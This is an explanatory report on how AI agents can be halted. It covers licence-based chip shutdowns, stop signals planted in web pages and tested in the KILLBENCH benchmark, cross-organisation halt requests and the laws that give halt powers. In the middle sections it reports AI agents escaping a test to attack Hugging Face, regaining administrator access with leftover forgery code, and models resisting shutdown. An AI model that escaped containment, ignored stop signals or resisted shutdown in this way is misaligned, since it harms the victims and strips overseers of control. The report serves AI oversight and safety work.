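The authority stops a chip by declining to renew its licence. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a command to stop.

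The drawback is that this method could take days to stop an agent. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. If the authority decided not to renew a three-day licence an hour after issuing it, an agent on the chip could run for almost three more days. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but make every chip more dependent on the licensing system. Attackers might also target the keys, since a thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve each use of a key.

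Switching off a chip is also too broad a response for most agents, because one chip can serve many customers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown would disrupt those customers' work and that many threats don't require one. The paper favours chips that normally run AI at full speed and slow down only when necessary.

None of this could help in an emergency soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that on-chip metering, the basis of designs like Petrie's, still needs research and has no working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, or roughly five and a half to eight years altogether. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep working without the switch during the changeover. Petrie's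 design is mainly meant to stop thieves and covert projects from using 10,000 or more chips, and it suits that purpose much better than stopping one faulty travel assistant.

### Agents on someone's own computer

Self-hosted agents built on open-weight models are harder to stop because they don't rely on an outside service to run the model. Once a user has downloaded the model, its developer can't remove it from her computer. The user also controls the agent's software and can delete any built-in stop function. If she won't cooperate, outsiders can only try to stop the agent through its host, its network or the accounts it uses.

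If she rents a server, the cloud provider can shut it down once it learns which customer is responsible, but she may then move the agent to another provider. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can split her computing among others, and that cloud providers' records don't cover machines people keep on their own premises. If the agent runs on her own computer, she is both host and operator, and stopping the machine without her agreement would generally require physical access to it.

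Her internet provider could cut the connection, but that would also disconnect the rest of her household, and she might reconnect through a mobile phone. Account controls take effect more gradually, because every bank, email service and website has to act separately, but they don't require anyone to find the computer. An agent that can't pay for anything, send email or log in to the sites it needs is much less dangerous, even if the model is still running.

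Whether a company can cut off an agent's access to its model depends on who controls the computer the model runs on. Many operators pay a company to run an open-weight model for them, and that company can refuse further requests just as OpenAI can. A provider can also cut off an agent that runs on someone's laptop if the agent calls the provider's commercial model over the internet.

### Stop signals on web pages

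A website can refuse an unknown agent's requests, but the agent may go elsewhere. Researchers have tested whether a site could instead stop the agent by placing a signal in the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduced KILLBENCH, a set of 550 harmful requests and 250 harmless tasks for web agents. The harmful requests, which include collecting personal data and scanning sites for security flaws, all use known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

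The researchers gave the harmful requests to ordinary text-based agents, agents that also process images, agents told beforehand to ignore stop signals, and an open-weight agent with its safeguards removed. They placed one of four kinds of signal on the second page each agent visited: a handwritten instruction, a legal warning, a string of text optimised by computer against another model, or a message selected by automated search for stopping many different agents.

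The main measure is the share of runs in which the agent stopped immediately, before doing anything harmful, excluding runs in which it refused the task before seeing a signal. The message found by automated search achieved 47.1% on average, the handwritten instruction 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%.

Results varied widely between models. The searched message stopped 98% of image-processing agents that used Grok-4.3, but the average stop rate across the four signals was 8.9% for agents that used Gemma 4 and 46.2% for those that used GPT-5.2. Telling a Grok-4.3 agent in advance to ignore stop signals cut the share of all runs that the searched message halted from 71% to 31%. The searched message stopped the open-weight agent without safeguards in 39% of runs, while the legal warning stopped it in less than 0.2%.

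These rates would probably be lower on a real website, because the benchmark ensured that every agent that continued to the second page received the signal. A real agent might never open that page, or its software might leave out the relevant text. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and the benchmark covers only agents that use websites.

The signals often stopped honest agents from completing their tasks. Agents using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of the harmless tasks without a signal, but only 22% with the searched message and 0.8% with the handwritten instruction. A hotel that put such a signal on every page would turn away most of the customers who book through an agent. It could turn away fewer by using signals only on sensitive pages, such as pages for changing a password or exporting customer data.

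Better security may also make the method less effective. The signals work like prompt injection, an attack that developers are trying to make their agents ignore. An agent that learned to disregard all commands from web pages would disregard a website's stop signal too. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation.

Lee and colleagues regard such signals as a stopgap. They would prefer an authenticated channel through which a website could state limits that agents must respect. A similar channel could carry a halt request to the operator's control software, which could stop the agent without any input from the model.

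## How could one organisation halt another's agent?

A website owner who wants an unknown agent stopped has to find its operator, show that the complaint is genuine, and learn whether the agent has stopped. No finished standard covers this exchange, though companies could build much of it from the tools they already use to cancel logins and report network abuse. A channel for stopping agents quickly would also attract people who want to stop harmless ones.

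### A halt request, step by step

Suppose that at 02:10 on a Sunday a malicious web page hijacks one of the travel company's assistants, which starts trying stolen passwords on guests' accounts at the hotel in Lisbon. The hotel doesn't recognise the agent, but its requests carry signatures. If both companies had a working halt channel, the next hour and a half might go like this:

1. At 02:12 the hotel's software blocks the agent from the login page and saves its requests.
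2. The signatures lead to travel.example, where the travel company publishes an address for halt requests.
3. At 02:14 the hotel sends a signed request to pause the agent for two hours, with twenty of the agent's login attempts attached.
4. The travel company's software checks the hotel's signature, then checks its own signatures on the login attempts.
5. At 02:15 it pauses the instance and its sub-agents, suspends their credentials, and returns a receipt listing what it stopped.
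6. The hotel watches its own logs to see whether the attempts have ended.
7. The travel company copies the instance's logs, instructions and memory before anyone can change them, and an engineer finds the page that hijacked it.
8. At 03:40 the engineer ends the hijacked session, tells the hotel, and restarts the customer's booking in a clean session.

The signatures protect the company against invented complaints, because the hotel doesn't have the private key and so couldn't have signed the login attempts itself. This works only if each signature covers the content of the request, which the Web Bot Auth draft doesn't require. Even then, the signatures prove only that the agent made the attempts, not that they were malicious, though there are few innocent reasons to log in under twenty different names.

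If an agent has no ID, the hotel has only a network address to go on. Public registers show which company holds the address, usually a host or internet provider, and that company must then work out which customer was using it. In July this method could have pointed to the wrong people. OpenAI reports that its agents broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login, and attacked Hugging Face from it. A complaint based on that program's address would have gone to Modal and then to the customer, who was also a victim. Modal and the customer could have closed that route, but they would not have known who ran the agents. A host in this position should be able to pass the complaint on with its own evidence attached.

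Preserving records can matter as much as stopping the agent. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files in the agents' outside storage account, they would have destroyed one of the clues that connected their investigation with Hugging Face's.

### Telephones and abuse mailboxes

Today the hotel would probably send an email. An internet standard from 1997 reserves the mailbox name "abuse" for complaints about activity from a domain. The registries that allocate network addresses also publish abuse contacts for the companies that hold those addresses. Many websites publish a file called security.txt, which tells people where to report security flaws.

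These contacts need no contract and work across borders. But the email is ordinary text, with no agreed way to prove who sent it, name the agent or say what should happen to it. The sender also doesn't know when, or whether, anyone will read it, and a small operator may have nobody watching its mailbox at 02:14 on a Sunday. A phone call is quicker if the hotel has the right number, but the person who answers still has to decide whether to believe the caller.

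Hugging Face and OpenAI also relied on direct contact to compare evidence in July. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. An operator that accepts halt requests would need responders who can be reached as readily, at least for cases its software can't resolve.

### What the message would contain

No standard defines a message for asking another organisation to halt an agent. The table combines existing drafts and adds fields where they leave gaps.

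| Field | In the hotel's request | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | travel.example and the instance's number | To stop one copy and leave the rest running |
| Sender and authority | The hotel's signature, and its status as the affected website | To know who is asking and on what basis |
| Evidence | Twenty signed login attempts, with times | To check the complaint against its own records |
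| Action wanted | Pause (the other choices are slow, cut one permission, or end) | To do no more than the problem requires |
| Scope | This instance and its sub-agents | To know how far the halt should reach |
| Expiry | 04:14 | To lift the halt if nobody confirms it |
| Acknowledgement | A request number and an address for the receipt | To report what it stopped and what it couldn't |
| Appeal | A contact at the hotel and an outside reviewer | To challenge a mistaken request |

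The authority a sender needs should depend on the scope of the request. A hotel can tell any agent to leave the hotel's website without anyone's permission. To have the agent stopped everywhere, the hotel should have to show evidence that the operator can check. An official who wants to compel the operator needs legal power, which the next chapter discusses.

A receipt should show whether the request has only arrived or the agent has stopped. It should also give a reason for any refusal, so that the hotel knows whether to send more evidence or contact the host. The request needs a short expiry time, separate from that of the halt, so that someone who copies it can't resend it later.

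Some operators already have controls that could carry out such requests. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch that can stop a single request, a session, one agent instance or a customer's entire account. The operator's staff use it, but a hotel dealing with the agent has no access to it.

### Cancelling tokens and sharing alerts

OAuth has had a standard for cancelling tokens, RFC 7009, since 2013. A program that no longer needs its token uses the standard to notify the service that issued the token. The travel company could cancel its assistant's access this way, but the hotel could not, because a program can cancel only tokens issued to it. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) points out that the standard also handles only one token at a time, leaves sub-agents' tokens valid, provides no way to give a reason and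 returns no details of what was cancelled.

Of the 2026 drafts, the one by Chen and Su of China Mobile probably comes closest to a halt message. They propose a new command that cancels an agent's tokens. The sender names the agent, gives a reason and sets how far down the chain of sub-agents the cancellation should go. The command can also suspend the agent's access for a number of seconds, or remove only some of its permissions. In the draft's example, the reply confirms the cancellation of fifteen tokens belonging to one agent and three sub-agents.

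The command goes to the service that issued the tokens, so it cuts off access without stopping the agent's programs. The draft also doesn't explain how an outsider such as the hotel would get permission to send the command. Its security section reads only "TBD", and the draft was due to expire on 29 October 2026.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a company send signed notices of security changes to other companies that have arranged to receive them. Two companion standards define the notices: CAEP covers changes to login sessions, and RISC covers changes to accounts (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*). All three standards are now final (Biometric Update, *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals*). If the traveller's login provider learned that someone had stolen her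 password, its notices could lead other services to end her sessions, including those her agent was using.

*Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among CAEP's adopters. Tulshibagwale co-wrote CAEP and, at the time of the article, was chief technology officer of SGNL, which had a commercial interest in the standard. Adoption also doesn't guarantee that two companies' products will work together, and a profile meant to ensure this was still a draft in July 2026.

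*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is written for "cooperating" transmitters and receivers. According to SGNL, CAEP connects services that share logged-in users, and each service sets its own policy on how to respond to notices. The hotel and the travel company would therefore have to set up a connection before the attack, and the travel company could still ignore the notice. The standards also don't define a notice that means "stop this agent", though someone could add one because the framework can carry different kinds of notice.

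*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using these alerts for agents instead of inventing a new system. The July version would let any agent, tool or service subscribe. A recipient should reduce access after a warning, and must stop relying on stored permissions that are no longer valid. This would address the problem of services accepting cancelled tokens from memory. The IETF's working group on the identity of programs has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. The proposal still deals mainly with access, so an agent that had already started a script elsewhere would need a separate stop.

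Website certificates offer a better model for dealing with strangers. Industry rules require the companies that issue certificates to accept problem reports at any hour and to send preliminary findings to the reporter and the certificate's owner within 24 hours. Some issuers will cancel a certificate automatically if the request is signed with the certificate's own private key, whoever sends it. But a day is too long to wait while an agent guesses passwords, and cancelling a certificate doesn't shut down the website that uses it.

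A website can also put a halt notice in its replies to an agent, which would help if the site couldn't identify the agent's operator. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard line of text for the notice, with fields for the reason, scope, contact and expiry. Munirathinam tested it on older models partway through a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped in none of 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80%. In a separate test, the software running the agent checked for the notice and ended the run itself, which worked in all 120 runs across six models.

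A website could use the notice to reach an agent's software without knowing who operates it, provided the software checks for the notice. But the notice is unsigned, so the software should let it end only the agent's dealings with that website. Otherwise, any web page could shut down any agent that visited it.

### False and malicious requests

A rival travel company could falsely claim that the assistant was attacking it, hoping to get the assistant taken offline on the busiest weekend of the summer. Someone who stole a trusted authority's signing key could do more damage, because operators would obey the false requests at once. False radio signals have stopped trains across Poland, which is a mild version of the same problem.

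An attacker could also send a large number of complaints that each look reasonable. Suppose an operator pauses an agent if staff have not dismissed a complaint about it within 30 minutes, and ten staff can each review four complaints in that time. They can review 40 in total. An attacker who sends 10,000 complaints at once, each about a different agent, could get more than 9,900 agents paused because nobody had reviewed the complaints in time.

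| Remedy | A rival's false request | A stolen authority key | A flood of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Show who sent it | Don't help, because the key is genuine | Let the operator limit each sender |
| Two-party approval | Helps if the second party checks the evidence | Forces the thief to steal two keys | Slows the flood, and real requests too |
| Limited scope | Confines the harm to a few agents | Caps what one key can stop | Caps the total |
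| Automatic expiry | Ends the halt within hours | Ends it, unless the thief keeps renewing | Clears the backlog of pauses |
| Penalties | Deter companies that operators can identify | Rarely deter an anonymous thief | Work only if someone traces the sender |

Limited scope looks like the most valuable of these defences, because it works even after the others fail. An operator could let each sender pause only a few of its agents an hour, and require a second approval for more. The second approver should work for a different organisation and see the evidence, or a single break-in could produce both approvals. Requiring two approvals for every request would be a mistake, since the hotel is unlikely to find a second approver at 02:14 on a Sunday.

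The example request in Chen and Su's draft uses a bearer token, which anyone who steals it could also use. A command that can cut off an agent and all of its sub-agents should at least require the sender to prove that it holds a private key.

US copyright law shows how penalties and appeals might work. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim in a takedown notice can be liable for damages. A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. Appeals for halted agents would need to take minutes or hours. Penalties would also have to spare honest mistakes, or websites might hesitate to report real attacks.

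### A thousand harmless agents

Honest requests can also cause many wrongful halts if a detector sends them automatically. Suppose a company monitors one million agents, of which ten are dangerous. Its detector catches 99% of dangerous agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would then request halts for about 1,000 harmless agents and about ten dangerous ones.

- Dangerous agents flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
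- Harmless agents flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If operators halted every flagged agent, they would stop about 1,000 harmless agents along with the ten dangerous ones. Catching every dangerous agent would hardly change this, because almost all the flagged agents are harmless. For half of the halts to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

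The assumed 99% detection rate is also optimistic. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so they may not represent ordinary failures. With the same false-alarm rate, a detector that caught half of the dangerous agents would stop five of them, along with the 1,000 harmless ones.

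A detector's flags are more likely to be correct when it checks only agents that victims have complained about. Suppose one in ten of the agents that websites complain about is dangerous, and the operator runs the same 99% detector only on those agents. Among 1,000 of them, the detector would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous agents and about one of the 900 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. This assumes that whatever misled the website doesn't also mislead the detector. Operators should therefore give more weight to a complaint backed by evidence than to an alert from a system that scans every agent.

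### Slowing an agent before stopping it

Operators could slow the 1,010 agents that the monitoring company flagged and check them again. If the second check confirmed 95% of the dangerous agents and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, operators would stop about nine dangerous agents and ten harmless ones. The other 990 harmless agents would only run slowly for a while. The second check has to use different evidence, such as the agent's instructions or the victim's logs, because it might otherwise repeat the first check's mistakes.

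Checking twice gives a dangerous agent more time to act. According to OpenAI, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from running code on one of its machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Slowing an agent limits what it can do during the review, but would not prevent a single disastrous action, such as deleting a company's backups.

In the example, halting every flagged agent immediately stops about 100 harmless agents for each dangerous one. If each wrongful halt costs 50 euros in lost business, stopping one dangerous agent costs about 5,000 euros. Immediate halts make sense if a dangerous agent would do more damage than that during the review. An agent that books the wrong rooms probably wouldn't, but one with administrator access to a hosting company easily could.

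The operator can match the response to the evidence. Unusual speed might justify only a lower rate limit, and suspicious payments might justify removing the agent's right to pay while it goes on searching. Clear signs of a hijacking call for an immediate halt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal for governing agents by contract, takes a similar approach. It would cancel an agent's authority and its sub-agents' credentials, but would only narrow that authority if a full stop would cause serious losses. The parties would agree on remedies and notice periods beforehand, so the hotel and the travel company would not have to argue about them during an incident.

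A time limit can keep a review from going on indefinitely. At OpenAI, staff who receive a serious alert about its research models are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on an automatic stop in case nobody responds. An operator could apply the same rule to outside complaints if it capped the number of pauses any sender could cause. In *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes a formal paused state in which an agent must wait for a designated person's decision. This proposal covers the operator's side of a halt but gives outsiders no way to request one.

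### Lifting a halt

Automatic expiry keeps harmless agents from being halted indefinitely, but it could also let a dangerous one restart. The two-hour limit on the hotel's request should apply only until the travel company reaches a decision. If the company finds that someone has hijacked the assistant, it should replace the pause with its own halt, which has no time limit. If it finds nothing wrong, it can lift the pause early and tell the hotel why.

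Before restarting the assistant, the company needs to fix the cause and check what the agent left behind. Lu recommends using a checked configuration and reviewing any saved instructions or other stored information the restarted system will use. OpenAI's experience in July supports both precautions. OpenAI resumed its tests after blocking the flaws it had found, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found key material and forgery code that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

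Everyone who acted on the halt also needs to learn when it is over. Otherwise a hotel may keep blocking an assistant that the travel company repaired days ago. Chen and Su's draft can suspend an agent for a fixed time but has no command to end the suspension early. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes a set of proposed protocols in which each agent's ID leads to a legally identifiable owner and a public log records suspensions and reinstatements. A website could check such a log before deciding whether to readmit the agent.

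A restart can also be gradual. The travel company might first let the assistant search for hotels, then let it spend money again after a day without complaints. OpenAI now approves restarts one workload at a time, with restricted network access and extra monitoring.

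## Who may order a halt?

The travel company can refuse the hotel's halt request, but it would have to obey a halt order. Few officials can issue one. Most laws and bills that mention halting apply only to very large models or to a short list of risky uses, so they don't cover a booking agent.

### Four questions about every stop

Perez argues that any law on stopping a machine has to settle what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are easy for an escalator, because anyone can see the danger and press the button.

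In the case of the hijacked travel assistant, each party has only part of what is needed to stop the agent. The hotel has the evidence but no authority over the companies that could stop it. A regulator might have that authority but not learn of the attack until days later.

Good evidence can also have no legal effect. If a law makes a stop depend on the provider's own risk assessment, the hotel's logs count only if the provider accepts them. When a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, everyone accepted that the company could cut off access, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a way around one model's safeguards justified the withdrawal and who should decide.

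### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the AI system in about 80% of incidents is based on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop the classification rules, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400. AI had played only an incidental part in 187 of those. Nothing stopped the AI system in 972 of the remaining 1,213.

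The study counts something as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the case still counts as one without a stop. The other 241 systems stopped for these reasons:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
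| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Official orders already account for 99 of the 241 stops, mostly under laws that have little to do with AI. For example, California's DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

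The models also classified the 972 systems that kept running by whether anyone could have stopped them. In 340 cases somebody could have but didn't. In the other 632 a stop was conceivable, but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. Among agentic systems, missing technology was more common than missing authority, with 30 cases compared with five. Fifteen of those 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which is too few to show what a travel assistant would typically lack.

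The 80% figure applies only to incidents in the database, which may leave out cases where somebody stopped an agent before it did any damage. The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements with rules fixed in advance and some personal judgement, then re-examined 24 of the harder cases in which the models had agreed and changed five. But of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 82.6% had no stop, so the overall result doesn't depend on how Perez settled the disagreements.

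The figure of 506 is much weaker evidence of a shortage of legal authority. Perez's rules count deepfakes and other AI-made content spread through platforms as a gap in the law, because victims mainly lack a right to have it removed. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Most of the apparent shortage therefore concerns content already circulating, not a running system that an official could order somebody to switch off.

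### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez also examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, a treaty, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the requirements in the EU act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law apply to systems in operation.

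The rest act on a service or its use. California's act, for instance, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Other customers can keep using the system.

Seven out of forty understates how much law there is. Thirteen are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or voluntary frameworks for companies, few of which could bind anyone. Perez left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, so California's power to clear robotaxis from an area isn't counted. The survey is probably also incomplete, and it relies on unofficial translations for China and Vietnam.

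Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides duties more clearly than the other national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension when necessary. Even this law doesn't specify the order in which an agent's parts should be shut down, and those parts may be spread across several companies.

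### The provisions compared

The table sets out two laws, a vetoed bill and a bill now before Congress.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Korea's emergency shutdown | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | "Intelligent information" technology and services in general | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Systems built with over $100 million of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them |
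| Who decides | The person overseeing the system, or the operator | The head of any central government agency | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | The overseer's judgement, or the operator's reason to think that normal use presents a risk | Imminent harm to life or body | Conditions the developer sets in advance | A serious incident that has already happened |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | None stated | "Promptly" | None fixed for the halt; confirmation "as soon as practicable" |
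| Review | None in these articles | The recipient may refuse for good cause | No official order to review | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies | None in the shutdown clause | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $20 million a day for defying an order |

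### Europe and Korea

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires the operator to suspend its use of a system that may present a risk even when used as instructed. EU lawmakers have postponed both duties, which will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027.

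Suppose a recruiter's agent starts rejecting every applicant over fifty. The employee overseeing the agent can stop it, and the recruiter must suspend it once there is reason to think that normal use puts people's rights at risk. But the recruiter decides whether there is such a reason, and the provider's instructions define normal use. An applicant who notices the pattern can complain to the national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

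That authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority itself can restrict or recall the system. No public authority, however, may press the Article 14 button. The European Commission can separately require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind on which most agents run. A recall would affect every agent that uses the model, so it is a poor way to stop a single agent.

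Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is broader and much shorter. The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown from a company that develops, uses or provides the technology. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to, so the request amounts to a halt order.

Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, since every agency has it and none has a dedicated organisation to use it. The science ministry can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

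### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down fully. The shutdown had to cover the training run, the model and any derivatives the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. The bill did not give any official the power to order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were.

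The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to have a kill switch and give officials the power to use it. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would set the detailed rules through the cybersecurity agency CISA within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

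The Secretary could order a halt after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, and would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
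- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating records, warn operators and users who might be affected, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other means. That is more than most halting laws require, and it guards against a company reporting a system as stopped when part of it is still running.

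The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The daily fine would affect smaller companies far more than larger ones. A company that just met the $500 million threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so a $20 million fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and paying it might be cheaper than stopping. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

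### A trigger both too wide and too narrow

The loss-of-control clause, read literally, covers some minor faults. If a malicious web page makes the travel assistant book a suite in Madrid, the system is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The bill lists more serious examples, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, but doesn't limit the clause to them. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so a court would presumably reject a nationwide shutdown over one booking. Requiring a minimum level of harm would be a better safeguard than relying on a court to intervene afterwards.

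The bill might also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, it applies to systems that companies offer to others, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The government could reply that the agents were no longer in the test once they were on the public internet, and that some ran on a model OpenAI sells. But a company would have good reason to dispute this while the attack was still under way.

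Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced the bill days after the incident became public. But the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the drafters probably didn't have this kind of case in mind. An amendment could easily extend the bill to any test in which a system reaches computers outside the test environment.

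### What Congress has done

By late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't, its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to the fourth-highest post in their leadership there.

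*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking a new model would not stop agents that already run on an older one. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. By mid-September, Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the November elections, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

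Congress could also limit what the states do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would prevent states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revision that would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revised text has yet to appear, and Lieu would oppose a bill that kept states from going further than the federal rules.

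### California's recommendations

California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the law doesn't specify what officials should do with a report, and gives them no power to halt the model. Nor does a similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, include either provision.

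In September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order that asked a group of experts, among other things, how companies and the state could make sure that somebody can shut down a dangerous model. The state's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends three changes that bear on halting:

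- Companies should have verified procedures for containing risks and shutting down their models.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident.

The requirement for verified procedures may be the most valuable of the three. As with an emergency stop in a factory, an inspector can learn little about whether a halt works by reading the written procedure. An outside tester could start a model on a copy of the company's systems, order a halt, and measure how long each part kept running. California has some of the legal framework for this, since Newsom recently signed laws on independent organisations that assess AI systems and on a public register of AI auditors.

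All three are nonbinding recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Such a law would go well beyond SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed and which left the decision to halt with the developer.

### Agents and victims outside the rules

None of these measures would help the hotel in Lisbon much. Booking travel isn't a high-risk use under the EU act, and the Korean law requires a threat to life, which repeated bookings don't pose. The travel company almost certainly earns too little from AI to fall under the AI Kill Switch Act. The developer of its model might be large enough, and the power to suspend one account or pattern of use could then be applied to the faulty agent. But a federal department is unlikely to intervene over forty hotel rooms.

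The hotel also has no formal way to start the process. Under the bill, an outsider can't demand an investigation, and the department doesn't have to answer complaints. Under the EU act, an operator that finds a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities, while outsiders have only a weak right to complain. Perez contrasts this with escalators and railway alarms, where the law lets bystanders act on what they see.

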